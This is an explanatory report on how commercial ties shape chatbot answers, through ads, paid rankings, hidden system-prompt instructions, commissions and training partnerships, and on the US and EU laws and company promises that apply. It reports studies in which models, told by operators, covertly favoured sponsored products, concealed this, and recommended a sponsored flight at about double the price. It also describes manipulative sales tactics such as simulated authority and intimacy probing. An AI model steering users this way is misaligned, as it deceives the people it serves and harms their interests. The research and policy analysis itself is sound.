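# Rules for Persuasive Chatbots: Independent Audits, Disclosure of Commercial Ties and Banned Techniques

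## How commercial influence enters a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The best known, ChatGPT, is made by the American company OpenAI and has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026). People use chatbots for help with homework and personal worries, and increasingly for shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

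Chatbots are expensive to train and run, and their use has grown faster than the revenue from it, so advertising is an obvious way to bring in more money. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had long carried search ads by the time the campaign group Privacy International wrote *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 and by the end of August was earning from them at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Ads are only one kind of commercial tie, which is any payment, partnership, commission or ownership link that gives a provider a stake in what its chatbot recommends.

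A runner might ask a chatbot which running shoes suit flat feet. An adviser with nothing to gain would name a few shoes and explain how they differ, but a shoe company, Brand A, may want its own shoe in the reply. Where its money can take effect depends on how the chatbot produces that reply. In many systems, as Kopp (2026) explains in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a study for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, the underlying model retains nothing between messages. For each request, the application around the model gathers the runner's question, the recent conversation, any saved memories, any web pages it has looked up, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model, which the user normally does not see). The model writes a reply based on this text and what it learned in training. The application then displays the reply, perhaps with other content around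 it. Brand A can try to pay for influence at almost any of these points.

### Ads and paid positions around the answer

The most visible route is a labelled ad. Brand A pays OpenAI, and the runner sees a box below the answer about flat feet with Brand A's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. OpenAI's help page on the basics of ChatGPT ads sets out this format. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes matching ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but no transcripts. The same rules kept ads away from health topics during the test. A question about flat feet could count as shopping or health, so whether the runner sees an ad may depend on how OpenAI's software classifies it.

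ChatGPT's ad system runs separately from the model that writes the answer, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to look up ads that might match. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and selects candidates, and an auction sets position and price. A different model writes a neutral introduction to the winning ad. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system uses intent over several turns of conversation rather than one search phrase.

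Anyone can take a screenshot of the ads a chatbot shows, and a researcher with many test accounts could count which brands appear beside which questions. Outsiders cannot easily confirm, however, that an ad had no influence on the answer above it. They could ask the same question from free accounts with ads and paid accounts without them and compare the replies, but the two tiers may run different models, in which case a difference would prove little.

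Brand A might instead buy a position. Shopping chatbots often reply with a row of product cards, and a retailer can sell the first card without changing the description of any shoe. The runner sees an ordered list and, if the provider chooses to add one, a "sponsored" tag, as in Amazon's shopping assistant. Without the tag, the order looks like a judgement of quality. Salvi and colleagues tested placement alone in a book-shopping experiment, listing paid titles first with neutral descriptions, and it changed choices only slightly. A tester could vary the question (narrow feet, a $60 limit, muddy trails) and check whether Brand A stays first even when it plainly does not suit the request. That would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, since a shoe might also stay first simply because it sells well.

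### Influence inside the answer

A company can pay a chatbot's operator, whether the chatbot's maker or a retailer that rents the model, to influence the text of its answers through the system prompt. For example, Brand A might pay for a line instructing the model to recommend a Brand A shoe first wherever one is at all suitable, and to dwell on its arch support. A runner asking for advice sees a paragraph that looks like any other. When Salvi and colleagues gave models this type of instruction, the effect on choices was large. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also told the model to conceal what it was doing.

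Versions of this are already on the market. Late in 2025, Walmart began testing what it calls Sponsored Prompt Ads in Sparky, its shopping assistant. In Kopp's example, a shopper who asks for a good protein powder gets a recommendation that names a brand whose maker paid for the mention, with a button to add it to the cart. The runner who asks about shoes could get the same kind of sponsored recommendation, meaning a product suggestion that appears, or gets better treatment, because of a commercial tie.

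A more open variant gives the brand its own chatbot. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which clicking an ad starts a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. Before the launch, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* (2026) said such an agent would answer questions, bring up products and collect sales leads. The conversation carries an ad label and stays separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers and the user's earlier chat, according to Choi (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. The runner who clicks would therefore know whose agent it is, but not its instructions. Snapchat's equivalent appears in the same tab as the app's other chats. Its first sponsor was the credit bureau Experian, whose agent steers people towards particular loans and credit cards. Kopp notes that the only sign of advertising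 is one light-grey "Ad" label.

A hidden line in a system prompt is hard but sometimes possible to detect from outside. If the same underlying model is available without the operator's instructions, a tester can put the shoe question to both versions several hundred times and see whether Brand A does better in one of them. The method fails if the operator changes the prompt from week to week or from user to user. It also shows only that the answers favor a brand, not why. Salvi and colleagues note more generally that auditing is difficult without the system's objectives, constraints and logs, all of which the provider holds.

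A commission works differently, because it is a motive rather than a channel. The provider lets the runner buy the shoes inside the chat and takes a percentage from the merchant on each sale. OpenAI introduced buying inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with merchants that included Etsy, Shopify and Walmart, according to DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* (2026). What the provider can expect to earn from showing a shoe is

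chance of purchase × price × commission rate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the runner has a 30 per cent chance of buying a well-suited $120 shoe that pays the provider a 3 per cent commission, and a 20 per cent chance of buying a less suitable $150 shoe that pays 8 per cent. Each time the provider shows a shoe, it earns an average of $1.08 from the first and $2.40 from the second. A system tuned to maximise revenue will show the less suitable shoe, even if nobody has instructed it to favour a brand. The runner and outsiders can both see the checkout button, and outsiders can test whether participating shops get more recommendations than others, but the commission rates are in private contracts.

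### Influence from training and from the open web

Training could also carry commercial influence. After a model has learned from a mass of text, its maker uses human ratings and other reward signals to adjust it towards the kinds of reply the company prefers. Suppose the provider signs a partnership with a sports retailer and trains the model on the retailer's catalogue, reviews and sales conversations. Either company might pay the other, since AI companies also pay for text. The model could then favour the retailer's stock in every conversation with the runner, even if nobody specifically asked for that. This is an inference from how training works, and the advertising formats that platforms have disclosed are mostly separate and labelled. Influence through training would be the hardest kind to detect. Publishing the system prompt would not reveal the preference, which is in the model's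 numerical weights, and a tester would have no copy without the retailer's training for comparison, only older versions or competitors' models with biases of their own.

Brand A can also try to influence answers without paying the chatbot's provider. It can use generative engine optimisation, which means tailoring web content so that chatbots mention or recommend a brand, much as companies have long tuned their pages to rank well on Google. Agencies that sell this service structure pages so that AI systems can read them easily, build up mentions on third-party sites, and monitor how often each chatbot names the client. Kopp cites academic work in which methods such as adding statistics, citations and quotations to a page raised its visibility in AI answers by up to 40 per cent. Brand A's agency might publish a survey of flat-footed runners and get three review sites to quote it, in the hope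 that chatbots will find it.

The runner sees what appears to be a neutral summary of the web, possibly with links. The provider earns nothing from the influence and may not know about it, so there is no commercial tie in the strict sense, and a rule that obliges providers to declare their own ties would miss this route completely. Outsiders can investigate it more easily than influence through training, since the pages are public and some chatbots cite them, but they would still have to work out which reviews someone paid for. The practice can also improve the answer the runner gets, as when a company publishes accurate measurements of its shoes because chatbots pick them up.

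### From the chat to ads elsewhere

A chatbot's owner can also use the question to target ads without changing the answer. Since December 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has used people's conversations with its AI features, including spoken ones, to personalise the content and ads it shows them across its platforms. Kopp reports that Meta offered no way to opt out. The runner asks Meta's assistant about flat feet, gets a fair reply, and the next day sees an ad for Brand A's shoes in an Instagram feed. Brand A paid Meta for the ad, and Meta used the chat to target it.

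Chatbot conversations are valuable to advertisers because people disclose so much in them. A runner who types "shoes flat feet" into a search engine might tell a chatbot that their knees hurt, that a doctor has advised losing weight and that money is tight this month. A coalition of 36 advocacy organisations complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, that Meta was exploiting "the most private forms of digital interaction". The user sees only an ad that fits suspiciously well. Researchers can test whether conversations influence ads by setting up matched accounts, using only one to chat with the assistant about flat feet, and comparing the ads that each receives.

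### Why a conversation differs from a page of search results

Search engines have sold positions beside their results for a quarter of a century. The paid links on a results page are separate from the unpaid ones, so readers can scroll past them, install an ad blocker or learn what they look like, although Salvi and colleagues note that many people struggle to tell them apart even there. Readers also choose among the results themselves. When a runner asks a chatbot for shoes, one model answers the question, selects three out of several hundred, describes them and defends the selection, and the runner never sees the shoes it left out.

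If a runner shopping for shoes objects to the price, a chatbot can work out the cost per mile. If the runner mentions sore knees, it can talk about cushioning. Each reply reveals what matters to that person, and the chatbot can use it in the next message. A good shop assistant does the same, but serves one customer at a time and visibly works for the shop. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) draws a comparison with celebrity endorsement, where a company films one advertisement for everybody because it cannot film one for each customer. A chatbot can tailor its message to each person. In the paper's example, a user asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner, and it names a restaurant that has paid for "airtime".

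That adaptability also makes a conversation harder to inspect. Two runners who type the same words may be recommended different shoes for different reasons. Kopp adds that a system can infer someone's mood or weak points within a single exchange and act on the inference without storing it, so there is no file for the user or a regulator to request.

All of this can also work in the runner's favor. Salvi and colleagues point out that dialogue can help people put vague preferences into words and think through trade-offs, and that a chatbot could flag misleading claims by sellers. A model can also ask about weekly mileage before it recommends anything, which a results page doesn't do. Because the same adaptability can help or harm the runner, the instructions and incentives behind it matter a great deal.

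### Persuasion, manipulation and persuasion knowledge

Persuasion is communication that changes what someone believes or chooses, whether by fair or unfair means. Burtell and Woodside speak of AI persuasion whenever an AI system changes what the people using it believe. They deliberately leave out intent, because a system may persuade people of things its designers never intended. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving reasons.

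A chatbot that tells a runner "Brand A's shoe has firmer arch support and costs $30 more" is using persuasion, even if a label discloses that Brand A paid for the message. It is using manipulation if it claims to be a podiatrist, a technique called simulated authority, in which the chatbot pretends to have an expert's standing. It is also manipulating the runner if it asks sympathetically about their injuries to find the fear that will close the sale, which is called intimacy probing.

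The hard case is a chatbot whose system prompt favours Brand A but whose statements are all true. It gives reasons but hides the commercial purpose behind them, so it manipulates under the definition used here. This differs from a shop assistant who does not mention a bonus scheme, because shop customers already know they are talking to a seller, whereas the runner believes the chatbot is an adviser. On this view, whether a true but one-sided pitch is manipulative depends partly on what the listener can be expected to know about the speaker.

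Marketing researchers call that background awareness persuasion knowledge, meaning a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and of how. The standard account is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In their model, a person facing a sales attempt draws on knowledge about the topic, about the party behind the attempt, and about persuasion itself, including the usual tactics and motives. People build up their knowledge of persuasion over a lifetime. Its chief effect is what Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. For example, someone may enjoy a stranger's compliment until they notice that the stranger sells suits, and then see it as a tactic and respond to it as one. They may still buy a suit because they think it is good.

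The runner is at a disadvantage in all three kinds of knowledge. They are asking because they know little about the topic. They know the provider's name but cannot see the system prompt or the contracts. And a paragraph of friendly advice lacks the cues that normally trigger persuasion knowledge, such as a banner, a jingle or a salesman's badge. A label is meant to restore one of those cues.

### Three proposed rules and a fourth view

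Disclosure rules would require providers to reveal who pays for a recommendation. Ad labels are a familiar example. Stronger versions would also require providers to reveal what the operator instructed the chatbot to achieve. Burtell and Woodside consider a more modest measure, identifying AI agents as AI, and conclude that none of the remedies they examine is foolproof.

In an independent audit, someone outside the company would measure how much a chatbot influences people and how it does so. The argument for these audits starts from the lack of access that Salvi and colleagues describe, and from Kopp's complaint that outsiders cannot inspect the tactics that companies' advertising systems learn.

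Bans would forbid particular techniques or settings regardless of labeling. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) wants the law to bar undisclosed promotion from chats that imitate friendship or intimacy. Kopp would limit what AI systems may do to minors.

The fourth view is that existing law against deceptive selling and the companies' own commitments are together enough. This view suits firms that sell the ads, and OpenAI already has a published policy that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's answers. Kopp rejects this view, arguing that much of current law governs the personal data a company holds, not what its systems can do with a passing remark. Figueroa is less dismissive and, alongside the proposed prohibition, considers how far consumer law could deal with the economic harm without new legislation.

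## The case for relying on existing law and company promises

Opponents of new rules for chatbots can point out that hiding a payment behind a recommendation is often illegal already. Consumer-protection law applies whether the recommendation appears in a magazine, on a search page or in a chat. Michael Atleson, in *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a June 2024 post for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reminded companies that "there's no AI exception to the laws on the books". If Brand A pays for a hidden line in a shopping assistant's system prompt, the FTC can object under existing law.

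Supporters of this view also think commercial chat does people some good. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) justifies ads mainly as a way to pay for free and cheap access. It adds that ads help small businesses find customers, and that buyers may soon be able to ask questions about an ad before they buy. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the IPA, the British advertising trade body, cites an estimate that consumer spending arranged through AI agents will grow from $944 billion in 2026 to $3.35 trillion in 2030. That forecast comes from within the advertising business, but if even a fraction of that spending occurs, a rule that makes shopping by chat less convenient will leave many people somewhat worse off.

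Users also have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token prompt (roughly twenty words) asking for a table defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. But users would first have to suspect that a recommendation was sponsored.

A law written for current products can quickly become outdated. ChatGPT's ads began in February 2026 as labelled boxes under answers. By September OpenAI was testing Sponsored Agents, and in October Bonifacic (2026) reported a test of display ads in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*. A law drafted that spring to cover the boxes could easily have missed the agents, whereas a general ban on deception covered them from the first day. Regulators can also damage themselves by acting too soon. Fentonmiller (2026) recalls in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the FTC proposed limits in 1978 on television ads for sugary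 food aimed at children. The Washington Post mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

### How American law applies

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Since 1984, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) explains, the FTC has considered a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it matters to what the consumer decides. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

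Suppose a shoe retailer's assistant offers to find "the best shoe for you", but Brand A has paid for an instruction in its system prompt that favours Brand A's shoes. The offer is a representation, and the failure to mention the payment is an omission. A reasonable runner would take the answer as a judgement about which shoe suits them, and would probably consider other shoes if they knew about the payment. The FTC would have a good case if it found out about the instruction. Its case would be weaker against an assistant that carries the shop's name and promises nothing, since customers expect a shop to promote some of its stock.

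Two older sets of FTC guidance add detail. Under the endorsement guides, anyone who endorses a product must disclose a "material connection" to the seller, such as a payment, if the audience would not expect it. The FTC wrote the guides with celebrities and later influencers in mind, but the 2023 revision also covers an endorser that only appears to be a person. The 2015 policy on native advertising, meaning ads that look like the content around them, treats an ad's format as deceptive if a reasonable person would not recognise it as an ad. A paid paragraph in a chatbot's reply fits that description well. Neither document creates new offences, so the FTC would still have to prove a breach of Section 5.

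The ban on unfair practices covers any practice that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh, even if the practice creates no false impression. The ban might cover a companion chatbot (one designed for an ongoing, emotionally expressive relationship) that uses a lonely person's attachment to sell upgrades. The FTC can count small losses to many people as substantial, but it has to show the losses.

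FTC staff applied these principles to chatbots in two posts. *The Luring Test*, from May 2023, said that AI output should clearly separate organic from paid content, and that people should know when an answer steers them to a product "because of a commercial relationship". Atleson's 2024 post repeated the first point. It added that companies should not exploit people's attachment to a bot to sell them more services or send them to affiliated businesses, and that a bot should not plead with a customer who tries to cancel. *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*, by Culp, Harned and Rovai, links this advice to the native-advertising guidance and to "automation bias", the tendency to put too much trust in machines that seem impartial.

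This advice now has weak standing. The FTC took down four years of business-guidance posts in March 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, and it also removed the article "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm". A copy of Atleson's post remains on a New York University website. Defenders of existing law can fairly answer that the posts were only staff advice and that Section 5 has not changed. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that the FTC has since restated that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

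That restatement came in July 2026, in a proposal with a different purpose. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies market their products as giving the best answer they can, so a company that secretly optimises for something else is deceiving its customers. Unintentional errors by a model do not count as deception. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains, a company may pursue other aims if it discloses them prominently, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further a chatbot departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the notice must be.

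The proposal targets ideology, but its reasoning also applies to commercial motives. In announcing it, the FTC (2026) described companies that distort output for "undisclosed ideological objectives", and the main example is a model that its developers trained to correct what they consider historical injustices. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reads the proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives" that users do not expect, and another firm, Steptoe, concludes that the developer's motive makes no difference. On that reading, a provider breaks the law if it advertises that it gives the best answer while quietly favouring the shoe that pays an 8 per cent commission.

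The official record still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed. A final version would only state how the FTC intends to use its existing powers. Fentonmiller opposes it, partly on free-speech grounds, and complains that it identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) want the agency to withdraw it and return to ordinary consumer protection. So people who would rather not have new chatbot laws disagree about how far existing laws reach.

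A court case would help settle that, but none of the FTC actions that PPC Land lists concerns a paid recommendation in a chat. The agency acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer, and against Air AI over claims about how well its customer-service product worked. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to report on child safety and on how they make money. Three months later it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a generative AI company, and now cites that decision as evidence that it takes care not to burden innovation.

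### How European law applies

European law is more specific about paid rankings. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices in general, much as Section 5 does, and lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. Since 2022 the list has included answering a consumer's online search without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement, or any payment made specifically to rank a product higher. The payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale in return for a better position.

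If the runner's question counts as an online search and the recommended shoes count as search results, this rule covers both the unlabelled first card and the hidden instruction to put Brand A first. But legislators wrote the rule for lists of results, and a court might decide that a paragraph of advice doesn't qualify. The regulator would then have to rely on the directive's general duty to make commercial intent clear where it isn't already clear from the context. That duty applies easily to chatbots, but the regulator must show that the failure to disclose was likely to change an average consumer's decision.

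The Consumer Rights Directive also requires online marketplaces, which are services that let consumers buy from other traders, to explain the main factors behind their ranking of offers and the relative importance of those factors before a sale. A chatbot with a checkout button seems to count as a marketplace, unlike one that only links to shops. Even where the duty applies, a provider could probably meet it with a general notice that relevance comes first, then price, then commercial terms, from which the runner would learn nothing about Brand A.

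The Digital Services Act contains the most detailed rules on labels. An online platform must label ads and tell users on whose behalf each ad appears, who paid for it and the main reasons they are seeing it. It may not use profiling to target ads at minors, or target anyone using profiles built on sensitive data such as health. The rule on health data could matter to a runner who has told a chatbot about bad knees. However, these rules may not cover chatbots, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, while a chatbot replies privately to one person.

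A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. If it has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it as a very large one, it must keep a public archive of its ads and pay for yearly independent audits. Those audits check compliance with the Act, not how strongly the service influences people. The AI Act's duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI does not require disclosure of payment.

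These rules have had little time to be applied to ChatGPT's ads. Advertisers across Europe could buy the ads directly only from 31 August 2026, the date of OpenAI's announcement.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI published five advertising principles in January 2026, about three weeks before its first ads. The central one, answer independence, is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, to let users turn off personalisation, to put trust ahead of revenue, and not to optimise for time spent in the app. The fifth principle ties advertising to the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages.

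OpenAI made two further commitments that applied only "during our test". It would not show ads in accounts where the user gave an age under 18 or its software predicted one, and ads could not appear near the topics of health, mental health or politics. In February, OpenAI said that independent answers, private conversations and user control "will always remain true", but it did not include either of these commitments. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August the company was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March.

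A company's public promise has legal force in the United States. If OpenAI tells users that ads do not influence answers and then lets ads influence them, it has made a false representation that the FTC can act on. This is probably the best argument for this approach, because a company that wants to reassure its users has to make promises that a regulator can later enforce. The company can still change a promise for the future if it announces the change.

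Outsiders have confirmed the part of OpenAI's promise that they can see. SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, checked more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 26 per cent of them. Every ad appeared below the answer and contained a single offer, according to Search Engine Land. About one in seven ads were essentially unrelated to the prompt, which does little to support the argument that ads help people find what they need. Another team, led by Emma Lurie, set up 91 simulated accounts, and Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that lower-income users were more likely to see ads. None of the five principles covers differences in ad exposure by income.

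Other companies' practices vary. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Google put ads into AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. SE Ranking found ads on 29 per cent of commercial queries in Google's AI Mode. Kopp's survey of nine companies lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI as confirmed or likely to show ads in AI chats, use the chats to target ads, or both.

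Anthropic markets its chatbot, Claude, as free of ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that this will be temporary, because costs will rise and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has already changed his mind about advertising once. Altman had earlier called ads a "last resort", according to Storyboard18.

The industry has also written rules for itself. In January 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the American trade body for online advertising, published a framework on disclosing AI. It calls for a notice to consumers only where the use of AI is material, meaning that it affects authenticity, identity or representation in a way that could mislead them. The framework is voluntary. It deals mainly with the use of AI to make ads, so a chatbot could follow it without telling the runner that Brand A paid.

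### Which routes of influence the rules catch

The table applies the rules to the runner's case. The entries are legal judgements that no court has tested on chatbots.

| Route | US law | EU law | OpenAI's promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad near the answer | Legal if the label is clear | Legal if the label is clear; more detail if the Digital Services Act applies | Allowed |
| Paid first position without a tag | Probably deceptive | Illegal if the reply counts as search results | Broken |
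| Hidden line in the system prompt | Deceptive if users expect neutral advice | Illegal as above, or as a misleading omission | Broken in ChatGPT; other operators not covered |
| Ranking tilted by commission | Deceptive if the company promises the best answer | Clear only if the merchant pays more for a higher rank | Broken, if answers must be the most helpful |
| Training on a partner's material | Arguable, very hard to prove | Arguable, very hard to prove | Unclear, since a partnership is not an ad |
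| Web content written to influence chatbots | Covers fake reviews and hidden sponsors, not usually the chatbot's provider | Much the same | Not covered |
| Chats used to target ads elsewhere | Mostly legal if the company is honest about it | Limits on sensitive data and minors | Chats stay private from advertisers, but OpenAI uses them to select ads |

Commissions are a harder case for existing law. In the earlier example, a system that maximised revenue favoured the less suitable shoe although nobody had told it to. The FTC's proposal concerns deliberate design decisions, and choosing to maximise revenue is one, so the American theory probably covers this case. The European ban on undisclosed paid ranking may not cover it if every merchant in a category pays a standard 8 per cent commission, because no merchant has then paid specifically for a higher position.

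Disclosure rules can also miss sponsored content that a chatbot finds on the open web. Suppose Brand A sponsors a review of its running shoe and the site labels it correctly. A chatbot draws on the review to recommend the shoe to a runner, without mentioning the label. Brand A and the site have followed the rules, and the chatbot's provider received no money, but the runner still gets a paid opinion that looks neutral.

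### Who would find out?

Critics of this approach mostly accept that secret payments are illegal, but object that nobody outside the company can see them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot tell whether OpenAI has adjusted an answer to favour a product, because they have no access to the model's training data or later adjustments. It also argues that advertisers are unlikely to remain content with a labelled box when the appeal of ChatGPT is its personal conversation.

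OpenAI's own evidence does not answer this. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August it said its measures of trust had "remained strong", but it gave no figures either time. Even good figures would not settle much, because people who don't notice that an answer favours a sponsor have no reason to lose trust. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reports that the company has promised third-party measurement to advertisers, who want to know whether their ads work. It also reports that OpenAI's advertising executives insist user experience comes before advertisers' returns. They may be sincere, but most campaigns now use bidding tied to clicks or other outcomes, so the company is under commercial pressure to favour advertisers' returns.

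Promises by a few famous companies also do not cover most of the places where a chatbot might sell something. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 websites with third-party chatbot plugins, many of them for customer service. The hidden instruction there comes from the chatbot's legitimate operator, so security checks against outside attackers do not help. Customers cannot count on the model to refuse the instruction either. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, in which the majority, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price.

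Enforcement also depends on politics. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that two Republican commissioners approved the July proposal as a presidential order instructed, and that commissioners a president can remove at will are likely to follow that president's priorities. An agency that deletes advice on paid content issued under one administration can also delete advice issued under the next.

For large companies, defenders can reasonably reply that the FTC can already compel a company to hand over information. In 2025 it ordered seven chatbot firms to explain, among other things, how they make money. It could ask OpenAI, Google or Amazon for system prompts, commission rates and ranking goals without any new law. That would not work for thousands of small shops, because an investigator would first need some reason to suspect a particular chatbot.

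## The case for disclosing who pays and what the chatbot is told to do

A disclosure rule would make the company responsible for revealing a hidden payment, rather than leaving investigators to uncover it. The company knows that Brand A paid, and it would have to tell the runner so when its chatbot recommends the shoe.

Knowing that a shoe company paid for a chatbot's advice gives a runner a reason to discount the praise, ask for alternatives or look the shoe up elsewhere. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, argue that a notice changes people's responses when they learn from it about an intent they didn't know of, and adds little when the intent is obvious. They also argue that covert influence is wrong because its purpose is concealed. On that view, the company owes the runner the information even if disclosure doesn't change what the runner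 buys.

Disclosure might also cause biased chatbots to lose customers. Suppose one shopping assistant is free and funded by commissions, while a rival charges $3 a month and accepts none. A runner who can't tell whether the free one favours certain shoes has little reason to pay, so the rival may fail even if its advice would save people far more than $3. If the free assistant's maker must reveal its commissions, reviewers can compare the two and the rival's maker can advertise a difference that customers can check.

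There is some evidence that people would react to these disclosures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Participants who saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties against the campaign, than participants who learned only that the chatbot was an AI. However, opinions about a political campaign are only weak evidence that customers would cancel subscriptions.

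### Five things a law could require

Proposals differ mainly in how much a company would have to reveal. The notices below are invented. In the last row, "optimised for" refers to the result that a system's makers measure and adjust it to increase.

| What the company must reveal | What the runner would read | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| That this is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI." | The runner, if the chatbot could pass for a person |
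| That someone paid for this item | "Sponsored recommendation." | The runner; researchers who count ads |
| Who paid | "Brand A, part of Parent Group, paid for this recommendation." | The runner; researchers and regulators who trace one advertiser across many chatbots |
| What the operator told the chatbot to achieve | "The shop has told this assistant to recommend a Brand A shoe first wherever one is suitable, and to dwell on its arch support." | The runner; regulators who compare the instructions with the shop's promises |
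| What the system is optimised for, and which partnerships shaped its training | "We tune this system mainly for revenue per recommendation. We trained it on a sports retailer's catalogue under a paid partnership." | Regulators and researchers; probably few runners |

### That the runner is talking to an AI

Among chatbot disclosures, a notice that the user is talking to an AI has the most legal backing. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Providers can decide how to design the notice.

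DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) describes similar duties in American states, which vary in scope. Maine requires a notice when a bot used in trade might mislead consumers into thinking it is human. New Jersey's law applies only to the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate, and California's applies only when whoever uses the bot intends to deceive people about what it is. Utah requires sellers to disclose that a bot is not human only if a consumer asks. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) would add federal disclosure duties for AI-generated content.

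This notice helps a runner whose shop has named its chat window "Anna" and added a photograph of an assistant, but it barely helps a ChatGPT user. At least 98 per cent of participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they had talked to a chatbot, including those who had seen no label. The notice could even make matters worse for someone who assumes a machine isn't selling anything.

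Some other new disclosure rules cover the use of AI to make ads rather than advertising in chatbot answers. New York requires advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers. A California bill, SB 1146, would do much the same for health products, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records that it passed the state senate in May. Neither disclosure would help the runner learn why a chatbot recommended Brand A.

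### That someone paid, and who

State legislators have written many chatbot bills, but very few address advertising inside the chat. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) covers 98 bills in 34 states. Of those that have passed at least one chamber, only two are coded as covering advertising within chatbot interactions. Both are from Utah, and one is inactive. Other state proposals approach advertising through data protection. The strictest would ban companies from selling chat logs or using what people type for ads, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026).

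The Utah bill that became law covers only mental health chatbots, not shopping assistants. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a mental health chatbot may advertise a specific product only if it clearly labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. Suppose a runner tells a therapy chatbot that an injury has left them miserable, and it suggests Brand A's shoes. The supplier would have to disclose its deal with Brand A. Even then, it would probably be breaking the law, which bans using what the runner typed to choose which product to advertise. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

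A U.S. House bill by Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, would go much further. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would apply to chatbots and AI search summaries with more than 50,000 monthly users. A company would have to disclose any commercial arrangement that leads its chatbot to mention a product, or that affects which brands the chatbot ranks or leaves out in general advice. It would also have to disclose when, under such an arrangement, a third party has supplied or funded the system prompt, a source the chatbot looks up, or fine-tuning data (text used to train a finished model further). An affiliate link, which earns the provider a commission, would always require a notice. The notice would have to appear with or before the recommendation, be visible without scrolling, and stay attached if the user saves or shares the conversation.

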